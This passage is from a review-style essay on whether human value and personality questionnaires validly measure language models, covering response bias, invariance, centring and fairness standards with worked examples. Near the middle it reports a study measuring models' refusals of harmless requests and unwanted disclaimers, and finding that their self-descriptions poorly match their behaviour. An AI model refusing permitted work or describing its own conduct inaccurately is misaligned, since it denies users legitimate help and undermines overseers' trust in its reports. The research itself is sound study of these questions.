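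A model could still have a steady tendency to favour safety in its advice, which would fit the modest definition of a construct that Ye and colleagues use for models. Researchers can test whether questionnaire answers reflect such a tendency without settling what a model is. A score close to the human average does not show that they do. If a model answers 4 to every item on a five-point scale and half the items are reverse-keyed, it scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. People's averages on the Big Five personality traits also tend to be about 3.

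### What counts as a population of models

Researchers estimate loadings and intercepts from a group of respondents, but it is unclear what a group of models would be. They can count each model as one respondent. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are versions of a few base models, so they are not independent as randomly chosen people are. No one has defined a representative sample of models. Researchers can also treat a single model as a population and question it many times.

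Sühr and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers to a Big Five test, which it took 100 times, with those of 470 people. One item describes someone who is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among the people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36 per cent of the variation in answers. Across GPT-4's runs, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6 per cent. The researchers had to drop 18 other items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

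This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a standardised loading also depends on how much the trait varies among the respondents. In people, the trait contributes 36 units of variance to this item and everything else contributes 64. If the trait's standard deviation were a third as large among the 100 runs, the trait would contribute 36 / 9 = 4 units. The loading would then be √(4 / (4 + 64)) = 0.24, even if the item worked exactly as it does in people. Repeated runs of one model might well differ that little. However, Sühr and colleagues report that invariance also failed when researchers created more variation by giving the model different personas.

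Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer questionnaires about work as those employees. For 10 of the models, the pattern of loadings on a work engagement scale matched the human pattern no better than chance. The models also used less of the rating scale. The typical standard deviation within one respondent's answers was 0.79 for models and 1.19 for people. The results show that a model can give plausible answers to single items without reproducing the relationships between items, although these scales did not measure values.

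### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) counted each of 56 models as one respondent. They used 29 instruments, five from a 300-item personality test and 24 on attitudes to risk, including tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They compared the models with large samples of people, including 20,993 who had taken the personality test.

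Their method compares forward-keyed items for a trait, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool". A respondent with a response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale or one option regardless of content, gives both items similar ratings. If m is the middle of the scale, t the level of the trait and b the bias, a respondent's expected averages are:

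forward-keyed items = t + b

reverse-keyed items = 2m − t + b

The trait score is the scale midpoint plus half the difference between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages. The response bias is half the sum of the two averages, minus the midpoint. If a person averages 4.0 on the forward-keyed items and 2.2 on the reverse-keyed ones on a five-point scale, the trait score is 3.9 and the bias is 0.1. If a model averages 4.0 and 3.6, its trait score is 3.2 and its bias is 0.8. A test with only forward-keyed items would have given both a score of 4.0.

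The same reasoning shows why the respondents in a group differ. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with higher forward averages have lower reverse averages, so the two correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the averages rise together. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. With r as this correlation, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is:

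(1 + r) / 2

This share was 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across the five personality traits, it ranged from 9 to 16 per cent among people and from 81 to 90 per cent among models.

These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any single answer comes from bias. The models' estimated traits cluster near the middle of the scale, which is evidence against the possibility that developers trained every model to be equally calm. With such training, the trait would hardly vary and even small biases would explain most of the differences, but the estimates should cluster at the calm end. Five of the models gave the same number to every item, and leaving them out weakened the positive correlations without reversing any.

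Among the 46 open-weight models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, bias fell slightly with size, but not significantly for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased. They had about as much bias as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so a tendency to please users does not explain the pattern.

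Response bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. On instruments whose items were all or nearly all keyed in the same direction, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign that the items measure one construct. On instruments with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, consistency fell to about zero. The larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less strongly the models' answers to different items correlated (a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 instruments, compared with −0.41 among people).

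### Why value inventories cannot run this check

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk, so their percentages do not show how much bias there is in models' value scores. Researchers cannot run the same check on Schwartz's portrait questionnaires, because a higher rating on nearly every item indicates more of the value being measured. A model's average for benevolence is therefore t + b, the value plus the bias, and there is no average of reverse-keyed items to separate the two.

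Opposite values on Schwartz's circle cannot replace reverse-keyed items, because people's raw ratings of opposite values seldom correlate negatively. The questions behind the cultural map help a little more. For example, a 10 for the importance of God moves a respondent toward traditional values, while a 10 for the justifiability of abortion moves them away. A model that always chose high numbers would therefore get a mixed score instead of an extreme one. But a mixed score doesn't show that a model answered this way, because a devout person who supports abortion rights would also get one.

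Reversing the order of the answer options for the whole questionnaire is not enough either, since Meyer and colleagues tried it and found the same dependence on reverse-keyed items. They suggest reversing the options for only half the items, which might separate bias from the trait without rewriting the items, but they have not tested this. Until someone does, a model's high alpha on a value inventory is weak evidence that the items measure a value.

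### Questionnaire answers and likely replies

A bias that is the same on every item does not change the order of a model's values, so the ranking can be right even when the scores are too high. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such rankings match the values in a model's ordinary output.

They gave eight open-weight models the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21. They then took 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots or advice columns and forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. If the ratings of a reply correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores for a value, the reply counted as expressing that value. From the models' word probabilities, Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to give each reply. They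 ranked the ten values by the average log-probability of the replies that expressed them, with these results:

| Value rankings compared | Average correlation | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| PVQ-40 and likely replies | 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.72 |
| PVQ-21 and likely replies | 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.64 |

The two questionnaires agree with each other far better than either agrees with the replies the models are likely to give users. The disagreement mostly varied from model to model, so no single correction would fix it, but power ranked higher in the likely replies than on the PVQ-40 in all eight models. This matters because a low rating for power is one of the most common findings about models. Ye and colleagues report that models usually favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security on Schwartz's questionnaires and rate power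 and achievement low.

To check whether the replies had much to do with the questionnaires, Song and colleagues set aside some of the human participants and used the rest to decide which values each reply expressed. Those set aside tended to identify more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles. The comparison with models slightly favours people, though, because judging how similar a reply is to one's own thinking is closer to filling in a questionnaire than writing a reply is.

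The log-probability of a reply also depends on its wording and length. Correcting for length changed some of the correlations, but the gap remained. The replies were reasonably natural for the models. When the researchers ranked the five replies to a question with ten that the model had written itself, the most likely of the five typically came fourth. But the researchers did not score the values in text that the models wrote freely.

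Outside researchers often cannot obtain these probabilities for commercial models, so the study covers only open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The gap could be smaller or larger in the chatbots most people use. *STONIC* and other studies that use different methods also find a gap. Ye and colleagues cite three studies in which questionnaire values differed from those in open-ended conversation, and point out that this undermines a basic assumption of value theory, that values hold across situations.

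### Rewording the questions

Song and colleagues then asked why the models answered the questionnaires so consistently. On the PVQ-40, the value an item belonged to explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23 per cent when items were assigned to values at random. For the likely replies, it explained about 4 per cent, no more than chance.

One explanation is that the models recognise what an item is about. A portrait of someone who thinks it is important to obey all the laws is close to a definition of conformity. When the researchers asked the models which construct each item measured, the models scored 0.69 on the PVQ-40 and 0.72 on the PVQ-21, where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.09 on the replies to users. A model that recognises a benevolence item can give it the rating that training has made typical for kindness, even if kindness has little influence on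 its other output.

To test this, Song and colleagues reworded all the items in the PVQ-40 and a 44-item personality test to make it less obvious what they measured. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. In the personality test, the share of variation that the traits explained fell from 49 to 24 per cent, with a drop in all eight models. In the PVQ-40, it fell from 53 to 43 per cent, but only five of the eight models showed a drop, a result that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

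The result may be weaker for values because the rewording did not disguise the value items very well. The models' recognition score fell only from 0.70 to 0.63 for the PVQ-40 items, but from 0.85 to 0.68 for the personality items. The reworded items may also measure their constructs less well, which would make people's answers less consistent too. But the questionnaire rankings agreed somewhat better with the likely replies after the rewording, which would be surprising if the new items were just worse.

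Four pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, provide further evidence. Instruction training raised the share explained by the PVQ-40's values from 42 to 61 per cent, but on the reworded items the share stayed at 45 per cent. This suggests that instruction training teaches models how to answer recognisable value questions. The p-value was 0.0625, the lowest that four pairs can produce in this kind of test.

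### Human-like structure under some prompts

Other researchers have found that models' answers can follow Schwartz's circle closely. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item PVQ to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They ran each prompt 300 times and compared the results with human data from 49 cultural groups. For each prompt, they mapped the nineteen values by multidimensional scaling and measured the map's distance from the human map, where 0 would be a perfect match.

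With the standard instructions, the distances ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. GPT-4 and the other models either hardly varied from run to run or rated items for the same value inconsistently. Rozen and colleagues then told the models to answer as a person who cares about one thing, such as obeying all rules and laws, and varied the value between runs. The distances fell to between 0.10 and 0.23. The models rated the named value highest, its neighbours on the circle fairly high and the opposite values low, although the prompt had mentioned only one value.

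The models must therefore have learned which values tend to go together in people. That is useful for simulating survey respondents, but it doesn't mean a model has such priorities when nobody assigns it any. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. A matching circle is also evidence only about correlations, so it cannot show that a model's average is comparable with Finland's.

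Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended the method to behaviour. They asked seven open-weight models to imagine being someone who prizes one of the ten values, such as power, and then gave them the PVQ-40 and five questionnaires on topics such as donating to charity and everyday habits. The similarity between the models' value structure and the human one was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. It was highest when the researchers mixed in answers from models with no assigned value, to represent the roughly half of people who have no single dominant value. The links between values and behaviour also resembled those in people, with an average correlation of about 0.59.

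In this study, however, the behaviour also consisted of questionnaire answers, and Song and colleagues found that a persona's effect on such answers may not extend to other output. When they told models to answer as, for example, an old or left-wing person, the models' PVQ-40 scores shifted in much the same direction as the real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. The average similarity was 0.60 for these scores and −0.03 for the likely replies, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Song and colleagues used demographic personas, and no comparable test exists for Yehudai's value prompts.

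Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, avoided rating scales. They had 35 people and 12 models arrange 140 statements about values in nine columns, from lowest to highest priority, with a fixed number of statements in each column, so a habit of agreeing could not affect the result. The match between a model's value structure and the human one never exceeded 0.37 out of 1. Models that ordered the statements more consistently did not match the human structure better. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced almost the same order every time and scored 0.07, while GPT-5.1's orders varied a good deal and scored 0.37. Two Qwen models each gave the same order in every run, so there was no variation from which to estimate a structure.

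The study's design partly explains those low scores. The human structure came from differences between 35 people, while each model's came from differences between ten runs of the same model, and those differences may be little more than random noise. The study is better evidence that a model's answers can be stable without being human-like than of how far any model's values are from people's.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models have values because their answers fluctuate around a stable centre. Part of their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict the emoji in a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer. Repeating an error in this task is consistent behaviour, but it has little to do with values. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable, at least within one questionnaire, so a stable centre could come from values, bias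 or both.

### Questionnaires written for models

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop borrowing human tests and to look for qualities on which models differ. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes five such values: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Some overlap with Schwartz's values. Among the models tested, social responsibility correlated at 0.65 with benevolence, and risk-taking at −0.78 with security. Rationality did not correlate strongly with any of Schwartz's values, so a human inventory may miss a difference between models.

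*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether a questionnaire about models' habits predicts what they do. The 300 items covered behaviour such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers, and about half of the direct statements were reverse-keyed. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five factors, all with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five factors.

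| Quality | Correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 |
| Deference (staying within the request) | −0.10 |
| Guardedness (caution and refusals) | −0.14 |
| Boldness (originality and opinions) | 0.10 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers and extra offers) | 0.40 |

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. People's ratings were not perfectly reliable, but they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because people rated it most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Even for verbosity, the result was too imprecise to rule out a correlation of zero.

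These qualities are not values, and 25 models are a small sample. But this questionnaire covered things that models do, included many reverse-keyed items and was highly reliable, and its scores were still a poor guide to behaviour. Replacing Schwartz's items with better ones may therefore not be enough if the new items also rely on models' descriptions of themselves. Tests of what models do with ordinary requests look more promising, but researchers would need human data from the same tasks to place a model near one country or another.

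## What normalising a model's scores does to a fairness verdict

Normalising can change which population a model appears to favour, even though the answers stay the same. The invented example below gives average ratings of four values by a model and two populations, P and Q, on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 means most important.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Tradition | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
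| Model | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Population P | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Population Q | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

The straight-line distance between two profiles is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps:

distance to P = √(0.5² + 1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.58

distance to Q = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2.00

On the raw scores, the model is nearer to P. An auditor who equates closeness with fairness, which is open to dispute, would conclude that the model favours P. Centring subtracts each row's mean from its four scores:

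| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Population P | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Population Q | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The model now matches Q exactly, while its distance to P is still 1.58, so the verdict reverses. With k values, the two distances are related as follows:

raw distance² = centred distance² + k × (gap between the means)²

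For Q this is 4 = 0 + 4 × 1², and for P it is 2.5 = 2.5 + 4 × 0². The model differs from Q only in the general level of its ratings, and from P only in its priorities.

The right verdict depends on why the model's mean is one point above Q's. Centring corrects the comparison if the model has a response bias toward high numbers or people in Q tend to choose low ones, but it hides a real difference if people in Q care less about all four goals. Response bias is a likely explanation for a model, since it accounted for most of the differences between models on personality tests, but we can't confirm it from the ratings alone.

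### An error in one value

Now suppose that the tradition items understate the importance of tradition in Q by s points, perhaps because of a poor translation. Q's true score for tradition is then 3 + s. After centring, the gaps between the model and Q are s/4, s/4, −3s/4 and s/4, so the distance is:

√(3 × (s/4)² + (3s/4)²) = 0.87s

This exceeds the distance to P, 1.58, once s passes about 1.83. The model is then nearer to P even on centred scores.

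An error of 1.83 points is very large. If tradition has three items and only one is faulty, that item would have to be off by 5.5 points, more than the length of the scale. But the verdict is this robust only because the model matched Q exactly and every other score was correct. If the items also overstate tradition in P by the same amount, an error of 1.25 in each population is enough to reverse the verdict.

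The raw verdict does not depend on s. The corrected raw distance to Q is √(3 + (1 − s)²), which never falls below 1.73, so the model stays nearer to P whatever the error. This is not evidence that the raw verdict is right, because the gap in means may still be an artefact.

### Other measures of distance

Studies of models use several measures of closeness, and some of them normalise without saying so. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) uses straight-line distance on the cultural map, as Tao and colleagues did. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), which compares what models treat as important in a culture with what its members do, uses correlation, cosine similarity and mean squared error side by side. In the invented case, these measures disagree:

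| Measure | P | Q | Nearer population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, raw | 1.58 | 2.00 | P |
| Mean squared error, raw | 0.63 | 1.00 | P |
| Average absolute gap, raw | 0.75 | 1.00 | P |
| Cosine similarity, raw | 0.985 | 0.998 | Q |
| Correlation | 0.67 | 1.00 | Q |
| Straight-line distance, centred | 1.58 | 0 | Q |

The formula for a correlation already subtracts each profile's mean and divides by its spread. *Knowing But Not Doing* centres the PVQ-40 scores of people and models before correlating them with their choices in everyday scenarios. The centring therefore makes no difference to those correlations. Cosine similarity ignores proportional differences, so it also favours Q, but only slightly, because the cosines of quite different profiles are close to 1 when all the ratings are positive.

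The word "normalised" can also refer to a much weaker adjustment than centring. Zhang and colleagues normalise World Values Survey answers by putting every question on a scale from 0 to 1, so that "rather important" becomes 0.66, and then average the answers to the questions assigned to each value. This makes questions with different numbers of options comparable, but a respondent who rates everything high still has high scores afterwards. In the invented case, rescaling would divide both raw distances by five, to 0.32 and 0.40, and the model would still be nearer to P.

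Other measures use the whole distribution of answers. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer option, this takes the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' shares, weights it by one group's share and sums the results. It can detect a divided population even when its average looks moderate. But it treats the options as unordered labels, so a model that chooses 5 where people choose 6 can be as far from them as one that chooses 1.

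Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with individual people. They put value and opinion questions from the European Social Survey, including the 21 portrait items, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. For each of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries, they then calculated:

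agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

They averaged this over the questions, without centring. Agreement was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with a difference of 0.09 between them.

Models that choose middle options score higher on this measure, because the middle of a scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Wightman and colleagues therefore calculated the agreement of an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint. It agreed more with some social groups than with others, only because some groups give less extreme answers. They conclude that this effect does not explain their main results, although it may contribute to them for the models that favour the middle, which are Mistral Large and either Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 (the main text and the appendix name different versions). The check is well designed, but it tests only for the effect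 of extreme responding. It cannot show whether some countries agree more with the models on the portrait items because people there rate every portrait higher.

### What centring removes and what it leaves

Centring a model's scores, like centring a country's, removes a tendency that raises or lowers all of its ratings equally, but leaves most of any effect specific to one value's items.

Centring removes a model's tendency to rate high only if that tendency raises every score equally, and the top of the scale can prevent this. If the model in the invented case would otherwise rate everything one point higher, benevolence and self-direction would stop at 6 instead of reaching 6.5. Its scores would be 6, 6, 5 and 4, and after centring it would be 0.5 away from Q instead of matching it.

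An item-specific effect cancels out only if it is the same in the model and the population. A vague English item might affect both in the same way, but a mistranslation will not cancel, because a model questioned in English is given the original wording while people in Q answered the translation.

Models also have item-specific effects, since training can teach them to approve of certain values on questionnaires. When Song and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-trained versions, questionnaire scores for socially approved qualities rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models' likelihood of expressing those qualities in replies rose in only seven and fell in five. So part of the rise in questionnaire scores seems specific to questionnaires.

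Centring also spreads such an effect over the other values. If training adds one point to the model's rating of benevolence alone, each of the other three centred scores falls by 0.25. The model then appears to give slightly less weight to power and tradition, although its ratings of them have not changed.

Errors in the model's score matter most on values where the two populations differ. Let L be the squared distance to the farther population minus the squared distance to the nearer one, and let g be the gap between the two populations on one value, all on centred scores. An error in the model's score for that value, in the direction that favours the nearer population, reverses the verdict once it exceeds:

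L / (2g)

In the invented case, L is 2.5. The populations differ by 1 on self-direction, so the verdict reverses if training has inflated the model's self-direction rating by more than 1.25 points. They differ by only 0.5 on benevolence, so training would have to inflate that rating by more than 2.5 points to reverse the verdict.

### Dividing by a model's spread

Some researchers also divide by a standard deviation, but a model has several, and they mean different things.

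One possible divisor is the spread of a single profile across the values, which in the invented case is 1.06 for the model and 0.61 for P. Dividing each profile by its own spread barely changes the result, since the distance to P becomes 1.62 and the distance to Q stays at 0. But if a population R had centred scores of +0.5, +0.5, −0.25 and −0.75, its priorities would be in the same order as the model's but half as pronounced, and the division would reduce its distance from the model from 1.06 to 0.

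One argument for treating R and the model alike is that a population profile averages over people who disagree, so it is flatter than a typical person's profile, while a model is usually asked to answer as one person. But a model with hardly any priorities then appears to have strong ones, and small errors in its answers are magnified.

In surveys of people, researchers usually use the standard deviation across respondents. If benevolence ratings in P have a standard deviation of 1, the model's gap of 0.5 is half a standard deviation, which indicates how unusual the model would be among people in P. A model has no respondents, so researchers may instead use the standard deviation across its repeated runs or prompts. If that is 0.05, the same gap is ten standard deviations, which indicates how consistently the model differs from P's average rather than how large the difference is.

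The variation across prompts also depends on which prompts the researchers choose. Adding unusual wordings increases the variation, so dividing a distance by it makes the model look closer to every population. The variation can also be zero, which makes division impossible, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the study by Nguyen and Ahmad and two Qwen models in the sorting study by Zheng and colleagues. A safer method is to divide both the model's and the population's scores by the human standard deviation and report the model's variation separately as uncertainty.

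### Centring in Value Portrait

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applied Schwartz's centring to 44 models. The researchers created a set of questions and replies and used it as a questionnaire, whereas Song and colleagues later used it to study likely replies. Each model rated, on a six-point scale, how similar a reply was to its "own thoughts". The researchers used three prompts, each with the answer options in both orders, and averaged the six ratings. A model's score for a value was its mean rating of the replies associated with that value, minus its mean rating of all replies.

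Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. Smaller models' scores varied much less across values than larger models' scores did. Han and colleagues attribute the general pattern to training that promotes ethical or socially approved answers. Centring cannot show whether this training changed the models' priorities or only how they rate such answers.

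These scores can be compared with a population's only if both are centred in the same way. The benchmark has several times as many items for some values as for others, while the European survey has two or three for each, so averaging over all items weights the values differently in each. If the model in the invented case had answered three benevolence items and one for each other value, its mean over all items would be 4.83 instead of 4.5. Every centred score would then be 0.33 lower, and the model would be 0.67 away from Q instead of matching it. Averaging the four value scores, instead of all the items, avoids this.

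Han and colleagues also compared differences within GPT-4o with those among 37,498 Europeans. When they told GPT-4o to answer as a man, it scored 0.51 higher on conformity and 0.58 higher on tradition than when it answered as a woman. Among the Europeans, the difference in conformity was only 0.02, and women scored 0.11 higher than men on tradition.

If training inflates GPT-4o's ratings of certain replies equally for both personas, this design removes the inflation by subtracting one persona's score from the other's. Comparing levels would leave it in, and centring cannot remove it. The sizes of the model's and the Europeans' gaps are not strictly comparable, because the model rated replies and the Europeans rated portraits. But a difference in units cannot explain why the gap in tradition has the opposite sign.

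### Forced sorting

Zheng and colleagues built normalisation into the task by having people and models sort statements into columns of fixed sizes. The nine columns, scored from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest), had to contain 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 of the 140 statements. The twelve models each ranked all the statements, and software placed the statements in columns by rank. Each model did the ranking ten times at each of two temperatures, which made 240 sorts.

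Every sort therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.14. This has the same effect as centring and dividing by the spread. It also removes the disagreement between measures, because when all profiles have the same mean and spread, straight-line distance and correlation always put them in the same order:

distance² = 1,280 × (1 − correlation)

The human sorts formed three shared viewpoints, which the researchers named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The researchers correlated each model's average order with each viewpoint and kept the highest correlation. Across the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the median of these correlations was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities were far from those of the 35 participants. This result is more relevant to a fairness verdict than the match between value structures. The participants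 came from 22 countries and do not represent any one population.

Even after sorting, the answers depend on the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average order correlated with the original one at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at the higher temperature. These figures come from only three runs per wording, but they are low enough to cast doubt on any match between this model and a population.

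A model can still rank the most widely approved statements highest. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a way to prevent this in a personality questionnaire. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how socially desirable each statement was, then paired statements about different traits that had nearly equal ratings. Nine models answered as 50 invented people, either honestly or trying to make the best possible impression.

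The instruction to impress significantly changed the scores in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary rating scales, but in only four with the matched pairs. The matched pairs recovered the invented people's traits somewhat less well, though usually acceptably, and yielded half as many answers. Okada and colleagues tested traits, not values, and they warn that desirability depends on culture. Statements matched for one population may therefore be unequally desirable in another, so an auditor comparing P and Q would need pairs matched in both.

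### What an auditor should report

An auditor should report the verdict on both raw and normalised scores, along with the gap in means. In the invented case, a reader would then see that the verdict for Q depends entirely on how one interprets a single point. If both sets of scores favour the same population, the auditor does not need to decide which interpretation is right.

The auditor should also repeat both calculations for each wording of the prompt and report how often each population comes out nearer. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend choosing the prompts in advance, testing at least one alternative and giving a margin of uncertainty for any position on the cultural map. They also advise excluding questions on which a model's noise exceeds the differences between models. This rule would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model, so it is hard to combine with a map that needs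 all ten answers.

Next, the auditor should state how large an intercept error the verdict can survive. These are the limits for the centred verdict in the invented case:

| Where the error is | Smallest error that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|
| Tradition in Q | 1.83 |
| Tradition in Q and P, in opposite directions | 1.25 |
| Self-direction or tradition in the model | 1.25 |
| Every value in P and Q, in the most damaging pattern | 0.42 |
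| Every value in P, Q and the model, in the most damaging pattern | 0.21 |

The auditor then needs evidence that the actual errors are smaller. Tests of approximate invariance give a rough guide for the human populations. The usual version tolerates typical differences of up to about 0.2 points between intercepts, and errors of that size in P and Q could not reverse this verdict, even in the worst pattern. The most lenient version tolerates 0.44, and errors of that size could reverse it. Neither figure is a strict maximum, and a test on people does not measure errors in the model's own scores. If the auditor has no evidence about those errors, the report should give the limit and say that nobody knows whether the model's error is below it.

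The last check is whether other inventories give the same verdict. Agreement between the PVQ-21 and the PVQ-40 is weak evidence, because both use portraits and they share many items. A stronger test uses a different kind of question. Chetvergov and colleagues compared the value profiles from ratings, choices and free answers. None of their models met the study's conditions for treating any two of these profiles as the same, partly because the software found too few values in the free answers. The study records such cases as unmeasured, not as disagreement, and an auditor should do the same.

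The choice of topics also matters. Wightman and colleagues found that, for most of their models, people's country of residence explained much less of their agreement with the model on the 21 portrait items than on the full set of questions, which also covered subjects such as gay rights and climate change. A model can therefore seem to favour some countries on political opinions, but much less so on basic values. If two inventories place a model nearer to different populations, the auditor should report both results and name the inventory used for each.

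## What fairness across populations could mean, and what training toward survey scores achieves

Even if an auditor knew exactly how far a model was from every population, a verdict would still require a standard of fairness. Suppose 60 per cent of people rate tradition 5 out of 6 and the other 40 per cent rate it 2. Different standards require different things of the model:

| Standard | What the model should do |
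|---|---|
| Equal closeness to both groups | Rate tradition 3.5 |
| Smallest total squared distance to all the people | Rate tradition 3.8 |
| Smallest total distance to all the people | Rate tradition 5 |
| Same distribution of answers as the people | Answer 5 in 60 per cent of runs and 2 in the rest |
| Presenting the range of reasonable views | Explain both views |
| Adapting to each user | Give tradition the weight that the user gives it |
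| Following principles that both groups could accept | The ratings do not settle this |

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define three of these standards in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). They call matching the distribution "distributional pluralism", presenting the range of views "Overton pluralism", and adapting to a given perspective "steerable pluralism".

### Equal closeness to every population

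If a model is equally close to every population, none of them can complain that it favours another. But a model can also meet this standard by being equally far from everyone. Suppose two populations have these centred scores:

| | Tradition | Self-direction | Power | Distance to P | Distance to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population P | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Population Q | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2.83 | 0 |
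| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Model 2 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Model 2 puts power first, which neither population does, and is as far from each population as the two are from each other. It is just as fair as Model 1 by the standard of equal closeness. Philosophers raise a similar "levelling-down" objection to equality in general, since one can achieve equality by making everyone worse off.

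When a model moves away from every population, the remaining inequality between them also looks smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' data, no two countries were more than 0.484 apart. A model 0.5 from its nearest country could therefore be almost twice as far from another, while a model 5 from its nearest could be at most 10 per cent farther from any other. Some models are already far from people, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average profile was 1.505 from the human average, nearly three times the average distance between people (0.527).

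Exact equality is also usually impossible for more than a few populations. On the two-axis cultural map, there is usually a point equally far from three countries (the centre of the circle through them), but not from four. With ten centred values, the limit is usually ten populations. An auditor could instead ask developers to minimise the largest distance between the model and any population. This rules out levelling down, but then only the few most extreme populations determine where the model should be.

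### Closeness in proportion to numbers

Counting people instead of populations, which seems more democratic, can still leave a minority of 40 per cent with no influence, depending on the formula. If the formula uses squared distances, the best rating in the first example is the average, 3.8, which nobody gave. If it uses plain distances, the best rating is the majority's own, 5, because each step toward the minority moves the rating closer to 40 people and farther from 60.

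On a world scale, such a standard would pull models toward the most populous countries. Wightman and colleagues did not weight countries by population, so that large ones would not drive their results. That is reasonable for describing Europe, but it gives a resident of a small country more weight than a resident of a large one.

Distributional pluralism avoids a single compromise by having the model give each answer as often as people do. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey but works badly for advice. If 20 per cent of a population think a husband may hit his wife, the model would tell one in five users who ask about it that he may. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. They also ask which population a general chatbot should match.

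### Minorities within a nation

A model can match a country's average and still be far from many of its people. If 90 per cent of people rate tradition 5 and 10 per cent rate it 2, the average is 4.7. A model that answers 4.7 matches the country's average exactly, but is 0.3 from the majority and 2.7 from the minority.

Matching the country's distribution of answers doesn't solve this problem. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two groups of equal size, one in which 80 per cent choose option A and one in which 20 per cent do. A model that swaps these figures when it answers for each group still chooses A half the time overall, as the population does, but badly misrepresents both groups.

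Wightman and colleagues measured how much such divisions matter in Europe. They tried to predict how closely each respondent agreed with each of ten models from the person's country, from 15 social traits such as education, income and religion, or from both. They tested every prediction on respondents whose data they had not used to fit it.

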